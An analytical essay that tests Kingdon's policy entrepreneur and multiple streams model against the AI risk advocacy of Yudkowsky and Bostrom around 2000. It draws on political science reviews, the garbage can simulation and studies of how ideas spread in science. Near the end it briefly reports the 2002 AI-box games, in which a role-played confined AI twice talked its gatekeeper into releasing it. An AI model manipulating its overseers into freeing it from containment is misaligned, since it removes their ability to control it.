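# Does Kingdon's policy entrepreneur model fit the AI risk advocates of around 2000?

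## Kingdon's model and the AI risk advocates of around 2000

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon explained how subjects come to a government's attention and how officials arrive at the few remedies they seriously consider. Much of his explanation depends on policy entrepreneurs, his term for advocates who put their own time, energy, reputation or money into a proposal and keep pushing it until there is a chance to enact it. Other political scientists have since developed the book into a general theory of policymaking, the multiple streams framework. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40* (2024), cite reviews that found 645 journal articles applying it to real cases between 2000 and 2022, on every continent except Antarctica. The framework is also used outside universities. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy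 adoption* (2026) offers policymakers four strategies, to be chosen according to the state of the problem, the policy and the politics, which are Kingdon's three headings.

Around 2000, a few people began organized advocacy about the danger that an artificial intelligence surpassing human abilities could, through bad design or misuse, end human civilization or cripple it permanently. Hardly anyone in government had considered this danger. The advocates resembled Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs in putting years of work and their reputations into one idea, and in repeating it while few people listened. But Kingdon developed his model by observing Washington, which these advocates did not lobby. They had no bill to promote or agency to petition, and they wrote for researchers, philosophers and possible donors. They most wanted to change the agenda of a research field, meaning the problems its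 members think worth their time, money, posts and journal space.

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies Kingdon's model to the AI risk advocates of around 2000, so deciding whether they were policy entrepreneurs requires comparing the parts of the model with what they did and where they did it. The parts need careful definition, since almost any success story will fit a loose enough notion of "windows" and "entrepreneurs".

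### A study of Washington

Kingdon asked a narrower question than the later spread of his framework suggests. He mostly studied what comes before final decisions, not the decisions themselves. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, his evidence included 247 interviews, held from 1976 to 1979 with people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health or transportation. He also used 23 case studies, government documents, party platforms, press coverage and opinion data. He never tried to turn the result into a general theory of policymaking. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point out that the 1995 and 2011 editions added more American cases and clarified some arguments, and that Kingdon left it to others to find out whether the model would work in France or Britain. Researchers appear in his evidence as a source of ideas for government,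 but he did not study how they choose their own problems.

Kingdon distinguishes between the governmental agenda, the decision agenda and alternatives. The governmental agenda is the list of subjects that officials and people close to them are paying serious attention to at a given time. The decision agenda is a shorter list within it, of subjects moving towards an authoritative decision such as a vote in Congress. Alternatives are the courses of action on a subject that people in government seriously consider. For example, the rising cost of hospital care can be on the governmental agenda for years without any particular bill about it reaching the decision agenda. During that time, specialists may be narrowing the alternatives from a dozen to two.

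Agendas and alternatives also come from different groups of people. According to SuperSummary, the administration (the president, his staff and his political appointees) came up as important in 94 percent of Kingdon's interviews, more than any other group, while the mass media did in only 26 percent. The president, prominent members of Congress, the media and the people around elections make up a visible cluster of participants, and what they attend to becomes the agenda. Academics, career officials and congressional staff make up a hidden cluster of specialists, who work out the alternatives but have much less power to put a new subject in front of the government.

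This division somewhat complicates the comparison with AI. By occupation, the advocates of around 2000 belong among the hidden specialists, if anywhere. But they were trying to set an agenda by getting people to take up AI risk as a subject, long before there were worked-out remedies to choose between.

### Streams, windows and coupling

Kingdon adapted the garbage can model, a theory of how organizations make decisions when their goals are unclear, to explain how a subject reaches the government's agenda. He described three streams running through the federal government, largely independent of one another and each moving at its own speed.

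In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that somebody ought to address. They may do so because of routine indicators such as costs or disease rates, bad news about an existing programme, or a focusing event, which is a disaster or other sudden event that draws attention to the condition. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress Kingdon's point that even a major event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry that people already had. They add that, under the model, attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to raise an alarm first and find the remedy afterwards.

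Remedies come from the policy stream, which Kingdon compared to the primeval soup of molecules that existed before life began. Ideas circulate in a community of specialists, where some combine and most disappear. Their advocates go through a long process of softening up, which means getting an audience used to an idea before any decision on it is due. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, a page of extracts from Kingdon's book, includes his list of their methods: "going to lunch, circulating papers, publishing articles, holding hearings, presenting testimony", and drafting bills. This can take years, so specialists have to start well before anyone in power has noticed the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis take several criteria for an idea's survival from Kingdon: whether it would work, whether it fits the specialists' values, whether its cost is tolerable, whether the public would accept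 it, and whether elected politicians are reasonably likely to be receptive.

The politics stream includes swings in the national mood, election results, pressure from interest groups and changes of personnel at the top. Politicians reach agreement by bargaining, whereas specialists in the policy stream try to persuade one another.

The streams can occasionally be joined during a policy window, a short period in which someone can connect a proposal to a problem and to favourable politics. Kingdon calls this coupling. Windows open because a pressing problem appears or because politics changes, most obviously when a new administration arrives. They close when participants feel that they have dealt with the matter, when they fail to get action, or when the event that opened the window fades. Most close unused. Kingdon therefore disliked the phrase "an idea whose time has come", at least where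 it suggests an irresistible force. He thought an idea's time comes when several separate conditions happen to hold at once and somebody is there to use them.

Kingdon's own case of health maintenance organizations (HMOs), plans that provide a member's medical care for a fixed payment in advance, includes every part of his model. In the problem stream, the indicator was federal spending on medical care, which officials could see rising in their budgets after Congress created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965. In the policy stream, prepaid group practice was available as a proposal. Specialists had argued about it for decades, and it had working examples, such as the Kaiser plans in California. In the politics stream, Richard Nixon's administration had taken office in 1969 and wanted a health initiative of its own. Paul Ellwood, a physician who headed a rehabilitation foundation in Minneapolis,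 joined the three streams. (He also ran the foundation's successor, InterStudy, which the American Hospital Association (2018) describes in an interview transcript as a health policy research organization.) Early in 1970 he met officials of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and proposed prepaid practice under a new name, as a way to restrain costs through competition. The department adopted the idea, and its 1971 white paper called for 1,700 HMOs in operation by 1980, as *HMOs Competition and Government* (1975) recounts. Congress passed an HMO act in 1973.

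The country came nowhere near 1,700. This is consistent with Kingdon's model, which covers how an idea reaches the agenda and leaves open whether the policy later works. With AI, people can easily mistake success in drawing attention to the danger for success in reducing it.

The streams can also fail to meet. In a chapter added to the second edition, Kingdon discussed Bill Clinton's 1993 health care initiative. The problem was recognized and the president had taken it up, but the specialists had not agreed on a proposal. Health care became prominent on the governmental agenda but had difficulty moving to the decision agenda.

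### Who counts as an entrepreneur

Mintrom, in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (2019), quotes the passage in which Kingdon defines policy entrepreneurs by their "willingness to invest their resources – time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" for a return that may come later. They may hold office or not, and Kingdon expressly includes people in interest groups and research organizations. Ellwood is a good example of the latter. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote a broader description from the same page of Kingdon, which calls entrepreneurs "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". Under "the prominence of ideas" alone, someone who only wants people to think about a danger would qualify.

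The rest of Kingdon's book, however, ties entrepreneurs closely to government. The return they hope for is mainly a policy they favour. In a line that Cairney and Zahariadis quote, advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Mintrom likewise defines policy entrepreneurs as people who work with others in and around government to promote policy innovations. Kingdon's definition allows entrepreneurs to hold many different positions but specifies much less about who will finally act on their ideas, probably because in his material it was always government. An outsider such as Ellwood became important by getting officials to adopt his plan.

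For a long time the framework lacked testable hypotheses. Nicole Herweg, Nikolaos Zahariadis and Reimut Zohlnhöfer have since put its main idea into one sentence, which Zohlnhöfer and Herweg repeat: agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. This is more useful for studying a historical case than a set of metaphors, because a historian can look for each of the three conditions separately. But the three authors claim only that the conditions together make agenda change more likely, not that it never happens without them, so no single case, including AI, could refute the hypothesis outright.

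### The advocates and their audiences

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The small nonprofit is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first Yudkowsky wanted the institute to build a self-improving AI soon, not to campaign about risk. Over the following year his emphasis moved to how such a system could remain benevolent towards humans, a goal the institute named Friendly AI. Its audience was anyone who might help build such an AI or support those who would, which in practice meant programmers, donors, and the transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits) who argued about the future on internet mailing lists.

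Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, came to the subject from academia. In 2002 he published "Existential Risks" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online journal with roots in the transhumanist movement. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. His list of such risks included a badly programmed superintelligence, nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. His readers were mostly philosophers, other scholars and fellow transhumanists. The first recommendation at the end of the paper was to raise the profile of the subject. Some of the others concerned governments, such as a framework for international action, but he did not tie any of the recommendations to a bill, agency or date.

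Others had worried about intelligent machines before either man did, but around 2000 the concern gained a permanent organization devoted to it and a scholarly vocabulary that classed AI with other threats to the human species. These resemble the investments in Kingdon's definition of a policy entrepreneur. Ellwood also ran a small research organization outside government, and the resemblance to him is close enough to be worth testing.

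### Four tests

The model's fit depends on whether its definition covers these advocates, whether their activities match those of policy entrepreneurs, whether their setting contains the parts the model needs, and whether the model predicts what happened.

Whether Yudkowsky and Bostrom meet Kingdon's definition depends almost entirely on how one reads the phrase "the prominence of ideas". Taken at face value, it easily includes them both. If the idea must be one for government to act on, they are excluded, or are at most entrepreneurs of some other kind. Åsa Knaggård's later refinement does not resolve this difficulty. She proposed a separate role, the problem broker, for people who frame a condition as a public problem without necessarily offering a remedy, which seems close to what Bostrom was doing in 2002. But Zohlnhöfer and Herweg report that her brokers work to make policymakers accept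 the frame, so this role also requires the policymaking audience that the AI risk advocates lacked.

The AI advocates' activities fit the model more easily, perhaps too easily. Like Kingdon's entrepreneurs, they circulated papers and talked over lunch. Kingdon's entrepreneurs also hold hearings and give testimony, which requires a legislature. Mintrom lists five strategies: framing problems, using and expanding networks, working with coalitions, leading by example, and scaling up a change. The founder of a charity or a school of painting does most of these things, so a match on general advocacy is weak evidence for the model. Brokerage would be better evidence, because Kingdon's entrepreneurs differ from other persistent advocates in coupling proposals to problems. To meet this test, the AI advocates would need to have joined a ready proposal to a problem that someone else already felt, at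 a moment when that person could act.

Whether the model fits the setting is a harder question, but there is a fair case that it can apply in other settings. Cairney and Zahariadis argue that its basic assumptions hold in all political systems: people can frame any problem in several ways, attention and time are short, and people make decisions before they have all the information. These assumptions apply to computer scientists as much as to senators. Scholars have already adapted the model to parliamentary systems and to autocracies, where one leader may dominate the politics stream.

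Still, those are all governments. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis sorted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 by subject and found that 27 percent were on health, 25 percent on governance and 13 percent on the environment. All twenty-two of their categories, including technology, are areas of public policy, and none covers how a discipline picks its problems. Cairney and Zahariadis note that Kingdon separated the streams partly to describe how the American system divides responsibilities, with a president who raises problems and a bureaucracy that produces solutions. A research field has no such formal division. Ellwood could also go and see officials who wanted a health proposal and had the authority to adopt one, whereas it is not obvious who in 2000 could have put Friendly AI on the agenda of computer science by agreeing to Yudkowsky's proposal. One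 can always find a stand-in for each missing part by defining the terms loosely, but Cairney and Zahariadis warn against stretching the concepts until they lose their practical meaning. A counterpart in science should serve the same function as the original. A window, for example, has to be temporary, and the chance of success has to be better inside it than outside.

The model's record at prediction is disputed even in the field it was built for. The political scientist Gary Mucciaroni argues in *The garbage can model* that the approach explains when agendas change better than it explains how or why, because it looks for constraints mainly in passing circumstances, such as problems that become hot and then cool, or majorities that come and go every few years. If he is right, timing is the fairest thing to test the model on, and AI risk provides a long period to study because the advocates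 were at work for many years before most of the field took notice. But an analyst can bias a test of timing without meaning to. A 2016 review by Michael Jones and colleagues, quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, found that people who apply the framework share its vocabulary but not definitions of its concepts. Someone who already knows in which year attention to AI risk rose can look for a striking event shortly before and call it the window. A fair test has to identify windows by some sign other than the change they are supposed to explain, and count the ones that opened and led to nothing.

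## What counts as an agenda and a decision in a scientific field

In Kingdon's model, agendas lead towards decisions that somebody with authority makes for everyone. After Congress passed the HMO Act in 1973, for example, many employers that offered health insurance had to include an HMO among the options if an approved one operated in their area, even if they had taken no part in the debate.

Nobody has the authority to decide for a whole research field. Its agenda is the sum of thousands of separate choices by people who mostly never meet. Whether Kingdon's model can describe such an agenda depends on who makes these choices and how much of the model requires a central decision.

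### Who makes the choices

The award of public research money is the closest thing a scientific field has to a government decision. At the US National Science Foundation, outside researchers review proposals and a programme officer recommends which ones to fund. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for much of the early work on AI, gives its programme managers more freedom, so a manager can sometimes start a line of research that a review panel would have turned down. Private donors can fund work without a panel's agreement.

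University departments mostly control posts. A department decides that it wants someone in computer vision, for example, a committee of its professors draws up a shortlist, and a dean approves the result. The wording of the advertisement may matter as much as the final choice, because candidates can't apply if no department advertises a post in their subject. A professor can stay for thirty years and train doctoral students in the same subject, so hiring probably changes a field's agenda more slowly but for longer than grants do.

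Journal editors choose articles on the advice of referees, and a guest editor may control a whole special issue. In computer science, much of the important work appears at conferences, where programme chairs and their committees choose the papers. Conference workshops often have their own organizers, who can accept a topic that the main committee would reject. Researchers choose what to work on within the limits that all these people set. A tenured professor can take up nearly any subject that needs no equipment, while a doctoral student has to find a willing supervisor.

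Each of these choices has its own small decision agenda, such as the proposals in front of a grant panel. Getting onto one can be easy. Anyone may submit a paper to a conference, whereas very few people can bring a bill to a vote in Congress. But nobody has to read an accepted paper, let alone change subject because of it.

Occasionally someone does make a rule for everybody in a field. In 2020 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every submitted paper to include a statement on its possible effects on society, which they replaced with a checklist a year later. The requirement applied to thousands of authors, but the organizers had no power to make any of them study those effects.

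A field therefore never adopts a problem on a particular date. One can track the number of articles, posts and grants devoted to it, but someone has to decide how high those numbers must be before the problem counts as part of the agenda. This makes timing harder to test than it is for Congress, where votes and hearings are recorded.

### A model that began in universities

Part of Kingdon's model came from academic life, which is one reason to expect it to work there. He adapted the garbage can model, which Cohen, March and Olsen introduced in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972) and based heavily on seven studies of universities. They described a university as an organized anarchy, meaning that its goals are vague or inconsistent, its members do not really understand how it produces its results, and people move in and out of its decisions as their other commitments allow.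 AI research in 2000 fits this description fairly well. Researchers disagreed about whether they were trying to reproduce human intelligence or to write useful software, and often could not say in advance which methods would work.

In such a place, according to Cohen and colleagues, decisions come out of four largely independent streams. Problems are whatever worries people inside or outside the organization, from pay to the current crises of mankind. Solutions are things somebody has to offer, with or without a problem in view. Their example is a computer, which is more than a remedy for payroll troubles because its maker wants to find a use for it. Participants come and go. Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organization to decide something, such as whom to hire, whether to sign a contract or how to spend a budget. The garbage can of the title is a choice opportunity,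 into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten participants, ten choices, twenty problems and twenty time periods. Two tables of ones and zeros determine which problems and participants can enter each choice. The access structure has a row for each problem and a column for each choice, with a one wherever that problem may come up in that choice. The decision structure has a row for each participant instead, with a one wherever that participant may take part in that choice.

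Each participant has some energy to spend in every period. The simulation multiplies this energy by a solution coefficient between 0 and 1, which it uses in place of individual solutions, to get the participant's effective energy. In each period, a participant works on whichever choice open to him is nearest to completion, and the program attaches each problem to one choice by a similar rule. The organization makes a choice once the effective energy spent on it reaches the total that its attached problems require.

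### A worked example

In one version of the simulation, the ten participants share 5.5 units of energy equally in each period, or 0.55 each. The solution coefficient is 0.6, so each contributes 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 units of effective energy. Suppose a single problem is attached to a choice and needs 3.3 units, the figure Cohen and colleagues used for an organization under heavy load. One participant alone would need 3.3 ÷ 0.33 = 10 periods to solve it, while all ten together would need one. In general, *n* participants need 10/*n* periods, rounded up, so three need four.

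By this arithmetic, recruiting participants helps a neglected problem only if the problem has access to a choice. If its row in the access structure contains only zeros, the problem stays unattached for all twenty periods, whether there is one participant or a hundred. (This goes slightly beyond the paper's own versions, in which every problem can reach at least one choice.) Cohen and colleagues call a problem latent when part of the organization recognizes it but nobody considers it relevant to any available choice. Meanwhile, the organization keeps making decisions. When a choice comes up with no problem attached and energy to spare, the participants make it quickly and without attention to existing problems. Cohen and colleagues call this deciding by oversight.

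The backers of the latent problem can respond by creating a choice of their own. In the simulation, they would add an eleventh column with a one in their problem's row. If only the founder may take part in the new choice, he needs ten periods to make it. If he lets in a second problem of the same size, he needs twenty, the whole length of the simulation. Three backers could deal with the original problem in four periods. But the ten older columns still have zeros in that row, so the organization still makes its existing decisions without considering the problem.

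As an illustration only, the problem could be the danger from superhuman AI in 2000, and the ten original choices could be grant rounds, hiring decisions and conference programmes in computer science. Hardly any of the people making those choices would have considered the danger relevant. Founding the Singularity Institute then corresponds to adding a column. The institute could decide whom to employ and what to publish, and AI risk was relevant to all of those decisions, but no department or programme committee had decided anything as a result. A row of pure zeros is an exaggeration, since Bostrom did publish a paper on the subject in a journal in 2002. But the journal had transhumanist roots, and its editor would have been more receptive than most.

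The energies in the example are assumptions, so it cannot show how long anything takes in a real field. But the full simulation does suggest that a problem can be ignored without anyone being hostile to it. Cohen and colleagues ran it in 324 situations, with different structures, loads and orders of arrival. On average the organization made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. In the runs where important problems had access to more choices than unimportant ones, it solved between 44 and 48 percent of the problems that were important, early or both, but only 25 percent of those that arrived late and ranked low, as AI risk did in the computer science of 2000.

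### A discipline is not a university

The seven studies were of universities. A university is an organization with a budget, a payroll and a head, and it can change its own access structure, the rules for which problems are relevant to which decisions. If its president rules that every hiring committee must consider teaching, teaching becomes relevant to all of those committees' decisions at once. In a discipline, each department, funder and journal controls only its own decisions. The AI risk advocates therefore could not win a general ruling that their problem was relevant, and would have had to persuade each group separately.

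A discipline is also easier to enter than a government. Anyone with enough money can set up an institute, a journal or a conference, whereas advocates whose bill is ignored by Congress cannot set up a second Congress to pass it. The new institution's decisions are as real as those of established ones, though they may carry little prestige. Founding an institution has no obvious place in Kingdon's model, in which entrepreneurs wait for an opening that other people control.

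Kingdon changed the garbage can model when he borrowed from it. He kept problems and solutions as separate streams but replaced the other two streams with the politics stream. The choice opportunity survives in his book mainly as the policy window. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, add that his streams interact in a more structured way than those in the garbage can model, since he held that only certain combinations of ideas and proposals are possible. The parts of his model that came from the study of universities therefore fit science best. He built the politics stream from what he saw in Washington, and it is much less clear what would replace it in computer science.

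### Five universal elements

Cairney and Jones (2016) make the most general argument for applying Kingdon's model elsewhere. In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, they argue that the garbage can model is so abstract that its insights apply well beyond the universities where it began, and that it helped Kingdon identify five elements of policymaking that could occur in any time or place.

Scientific problems are often ambiguous, meaning that people can frame them in many ways. A researcher in 2000 could have treated the danger from advanced AI as an engineering fault, a puzzle in moral philosophy or a plot from science fiction. But fields limit which framings count. Computer scientists usually want a problem stated in a form that somebody could make progress on. They may see a worry that nobody has stated that way as outside their subject, even if they share it.

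The second element, competition for attention, also exists in science, but it is weaker. Few problems reach the top of a government's agenda because a president and a legislature can handle only so many at a time. A discipline has thousands of members who can work on thousands of problems at once. It is limited instead by posts, money and places in the best journals, so a problem can survive for years at the edge of a field without displacing the central ones.

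Cairney and Jones describe the third as an imperfect selection process, in which new information is hard to gather and open to manipulation. Peer review is meant to reduce these problems, with mixed success. Sociologists of science have long argued that the same work gets more credit when it comes from a famous researcher than from an unknown one, which would have counted against a self-taught twenty-year-old writer.

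Limited time, the fourth, fits individual researchers much better than it fits their fields. Cairney and Jones mean that people have to choose before they are clear about what they want. Researchers with grant deadlines or temporary contracts face this pressure, but a field has no deadline for taking a position. Congress has to pass budgets and face elections, whereas computer science could leave the risks of superhuman AI undiscussed for another ten years without missing a deadline. Kingdon's windows prompt action in large part because people know they will close, so an advocate has less leverage in a field that doesn't have to decide.

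The last element, that decision-making is neither fully rational nor linear, holds in science and, as far as anyone knows, everywhere else. The other four are nearly as general. All five would describe a family choosing a house, even though a family has no politics stream. The five elements therefore show that nothing in the nature of research rules out Kingdon's approach, but they cannot show that a field has separate streams that meet in windows, which is the explanatory part of his model.

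### What changed in other political systems

Scholars who applied the framework outside the United States had to alter it, and their changes give some idea of how far it can be adapted. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg report that the main change for parliamentary systems is to the role of political parties, which matter more than national mood or interest groups in the politics stream. Parties also enter the policy stream, because their experts help work out the proposals. Researchers have also added a second coupling, after the agenda is set, in which a minister or other leading politician assembles a majority through concessions and package deals.

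The framework needed somewhat more adaptation for autocracies. An autocrat can ignore most problems that do not threaten his survival, so problems get a more selective response than in a democracy. Specialists have to ask above all whether the leader is likely to approve of an idea. Cairney and Jones also describe a study from China that is awkward for the framework as a whole, in which a proposal's technical infeasibility helped bring about change. Kingdon expected proposals to survive only if they looked workable.

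It is doubtful whether the European Union has a public mood at all. Cairney and Jones also found studies in which nobody was sure which European Commission department was responsible for a subject, so advocates could frame it to suit the department they preferred. Many of the proposals came from outside the political system under study. In *Ambiguity, multiple streams, and EU policy* (2013), Robert Ackrill, Adrian Kay and Nikolaos Zahariadis reviewed such adaptations and looked for ways to improve the accounts of entrepreneurs and policy windows.

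Of the three, the EU is the most like a research field. As in the EU, someone worried about AI around 2000 could present the subject differently to different audiences, as philosophy to one and computer science to another, and no one was clearly responsible for it. But once a department of the Commission takes on a subject, it can draft a law. In each adaptation, scholars changed the framework's account of who holds authority and how they use it, but every case had an authority to describe. A scientific field has none, so these cases don't show whether the framework would work there.

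Some of the smaller-scale evidence is more encouraging. Cairney and Jones mention three studies of local and regional government which suggest that a policy entrepreneur can achieve more there than at national level. A research specialty is also small, and one energetic person can get to know most of the people who matter in a community of a few hundred. But a survey of people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools found that the same participants dealt with both problems and solutions, so those two streams were not separate. This is likely to be common in science, where a researcher who points out a problem is usually expected to propose a way to study it.

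### What the published applications cover

Reviewers have examined 311 articles applying the framework from 2000 to 2013 and another 334 up to 2022, for the total of 645 that Zohlnhöfer and Herweg cite. As far as the reviews show, none concerns the agenda of a scientific field. The later articles are all categorized by area of public policy. For the earlier ones, Cairney and Jones report counts by country and level of government, categories that don't fit a discipline. They also read 41 of the better applications closely. Twenty dealt with national policymaking, thirteen with states, regions or localities, and eight with international bodies, seven of those with the EU and one with the United Nations. An article about how a discipline chooses its problems may be among the 645, but the reviewers did not single one out.

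The framework's wide use is also weaker evidence of its explanatory power than it appears. Cairney and Jones attribute much of its popularity to a low "barrier to entry". A researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis. The 311 articles were selected from 1,933 publications citing the framework, most of which mentioned it only in passing. Only 39 of the 311 stated clear hypotheses, and about a third discussed all five of the framework's main concepts. DeLeo and colleagues accept that the lack of shared definitions has held the theory back. According to a panel text from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), the framework's own scholars still wanted more standardized definitions and measures after a 2024 meeting in Dublin. Because the framework's terms are so easy to apply, applying them to computer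 science might show only that they can be used there too.

This literature does describe one scientific agenda, almost by accident, which is that of policy scholars themselves. When the political scientist Paul Sabatier was putting together a book on the leading theories of the policy process, he invited Kingdon to present his model. Kingdon declined, and Zahariadis wrote the chapter. Zahariadis had also named the framework and was probably the first to apply it outside the United States, to France and Britain. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg call him an "academic entrepreneur", a phrase Zohlnhöfer had used earlier with Friedbert Rüb.

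The label is casual, and they do not look for streams or windows in their own discipline. Still, their account resembles the picture of a field given above. Applications appeared through the 1990s and 2000s, mostly in isolation from one another. Interest in improving the theory grew in the 2010s, probably after a 2013 workshop that led to a journal forum and then an edited volume. Further workshops and special issues followed. Sabatier, the workshop's organizers and the journal's editors each controlled one occasion, and no one decided on behalf of political science that the framework was important. Zahariadis was persistent and worked for years, much like Kingdon's entrepreneurs. But unlike the AI risk advocates in 2000, he had colleagues who already regarded explaining policymaking as their job, so he was offering them a tool for a problem they had.

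### How new ideas spread in science

Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, offer the best evidence here on whether persistent champions make much difference to what a field discusses. They used software to identify phrases that stood for distinct ideas in the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles from the Web of Science, a large database of journals. They kept 56,540 phrases that first appeared between 1993 and 2016, such as "dark energy" and "CRISPR". For each idea in each year, they measured several features of the people using it and of the established ideas that appeared alongside it, and counted the articles that used it the following year. In their statistical model, they controlled for the idea's age, its discipline, the standing of the journals and other differences.

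The strongest of the six features tested was how consistently an idea appeared with the same established ideas from year to year. An increase of one standard deviation in this consistency went with 53 percent more articles in the following year. Ideas also spread further when they sat among closely related concepts within an existing line of research (25 percent more) and when they appeared alongside prominent concepts (15 percent more). The largest effect among the social features was that an idea appeared in about 15 percent fewer articles when its users had mostly collaborated with one another already.

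Keeping the same authors had almost no effect on an idea's success, about 2 percent, although Cheng and colleagues had expected it to help. Having prominent authors helped by about 5 percent. Most of the effects were small in an idea's first years and grew as it aged. Ideas typically caught on slowly before their use accelerated.

This fits part of Kingdon's thinking. He compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, and he expected specialists to reject ideas that did not suit their values. In these results too, an idea's surroundings matter more than its supporters' determination. But those surroundings are other ideas and research communities, and they include nothing like an election or a new administration. The gradual average growth also looks more like many small choices adding up than like one decisive moment. However, an average can hide sudden jumps in individual cases,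 and Cheng and colleagues did not look for windows.

Their result on authors also does not show that champions are useless. It measures how steadily all the previous year's authors kept using a term, so one tireless person among several hundred would hardly affect it. The study shows associations, not causes, and it counts articles that mention an idea only to dismiss it. A more serious problem for this case is that the study counts an idea only if it appears in the title or abstract of a journal article. Most writing on AI risk around 2000 was on websites and mailing lists, and computer science publishes heavily in conference proceedings, which a collection of journal articles covers poorly.

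With those reservations, the findings suggest that Friendly AI began at a disadvantage. The term was new, and the people who used it mostly knew one another and wrote in their own vocabulary, with few links to the problems computer scientists were already working on. Yudkowsky looks like a policy entrepreneur partly because he was persistent, but persistence alone would probably not have made up for the lack of links to existing work.

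## What the advocates invested and whom they tried to persuade

Kingdon considered persistence probably the most important quality of successful policy entrepreneurs, but he did not think it was enough. They also had some claim to a hearing, which came from expertise, speaking for a large group or holding a post with authority, and they had political connections or a reputation for negotiating well.

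*Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (2009), by Michael Mintrom and Phillipa Norman, gives a later list of what policy entrepreneurs do. They understand the motives and worries of the people they deal with, which the paper calls social acuity. They also define problems in ways that attract support, build teams, and lead by example, perhaps by running a small trial of a policy so that nervous officials can see it work.

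Either list could describe someone trying to change a research field, but negotiating skill, for example, helps only if the other side has something to give. Yudkowsky and Bostrom approached donors, philosophers and AI researchers, and each group could offer very different things.

### The plan of January 2000

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, that he had put a book-length document online. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out how to create an intelligence smarter than any human, the event he called the Singularity, by building a "seed AI", a program that could redesign itself. The table of contents in his announcement, *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), listed the length of each part. He gave 36 kilobytes to persuading audiences, 48 to running an institute and 8 to research strategy.

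Yudkowsky wrote the Plan mainly to avert a danger other than AI. He expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, to lead to a war that could kill everyone, and he thought the technology might well arrive by 2010. His remedy was to build a superhuman AI first. He even worried that the institute's board might panic at the last moment and demand unworkable safety rules. By June 2001 he had written a second long work, *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to make such a system benevolent. The problem he was trying to solve had changed more than his proposal, which was to build the right AI before something terrible happened. This fits Kingdon's view that advocates often have a favourite solution and look for problems to attach it to.

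Yudkowsky later added a warning that much of the Plan had become obsolete once the Singularity Institute existed. He no longer thought it necessary to start an AI industry, and he wanted a private research team instead of open-source volunteers. The advice on setting up an institute was also no longer needed. The Plan is therefore good evidence of what he intended at the start of 2000, but weaker evidence of what the institute later did.

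Yudkowsky estimated that the institute would need about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, with one developer working on a programming language and Yudkowsky on AI. About $10 million would pay for development teams and professional writers. He expected the money to come from private foundations and rich individuals, and he preferred individuals because foundations usually pay for a particular project. He thought the best outcome would be a single donor wealthy enough that the institute could stop worrying about funds.

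Yudkowsky wanted somebody else to lead the institute. A founder has to telephone foundations, talk to donors and give interviews, and Yudkowsky wrote that the usual personality traits of founders "are not mine". He also wanted to limit the board's power. Funders who had merely thought the Singularity sounded exciting might lose their nerve, so he proposed to leave decisions about the AI's design to its engineers, who could take their code elsewhere if the board interfered. He knew of three volunteers who might help part-time, but he thought it a mistake to depend on people's willingness to make sacrifices and wanted to pay anyone who worked full-time.

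Yudkowsky most wanted to reach "Internet tycoons and programmers", who would hear the whole argument. Science fiction fans and readers of *Wired* would get a milder version. He hoped politicians would not interfere, and he planned to address the general public only when it became necessary. He hardly mentioned academic AI researchers. He thought their field was still "crippled" by old ideologies and doubted that telling them about the project was worth the controversy. He expected to find the talent he needed in cognitive science or among programmers.

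At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky was not trying to change the agenda of computer science. He took up that aim gradually. In April 2001 he reported in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute was "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects".

### How well the two men fit the lists

The scores below are rough judgements of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had each done by the end of 2005. The first three qualities are Kingdon's and the other four are Mintrom and Norman's.

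| Quality | Yudkowsky | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to a hearing | Weak | Strong among philosophers |
| Connections or negotiating skill | Partial | Partial |
| Persistence | Strong | Strong |
| Social acuity | Partial | Strong |
| Defining problems | Partial | Strong |
| Building teams | Weak | Partial |
| Leading by example | Weak | Partial |

Yudkowsky had no degree and no post at a university or an established laboratory, so he could only point to his own writing. Bostrom published in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, in 1999, finished his doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000, taught at Yale and then moved to Oxford. His record gave him credibility among philosophers, but computer scientists had no special reason to defer to him about software.

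Both men had connections, mostly among transhumanists. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and joined the Singularity Institute's new advisory board in October 2004. Yudkowsky also had unusual evidence of negotiating skill. In 2002 he twice played an AI locked in a computer, while a volunteer played the gatekeeper who decided whether to let it out. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the gatekeeper let the AI out both times. But persuading a willing volunteer in a game is very different from persuading a computer science department to advertise a post.

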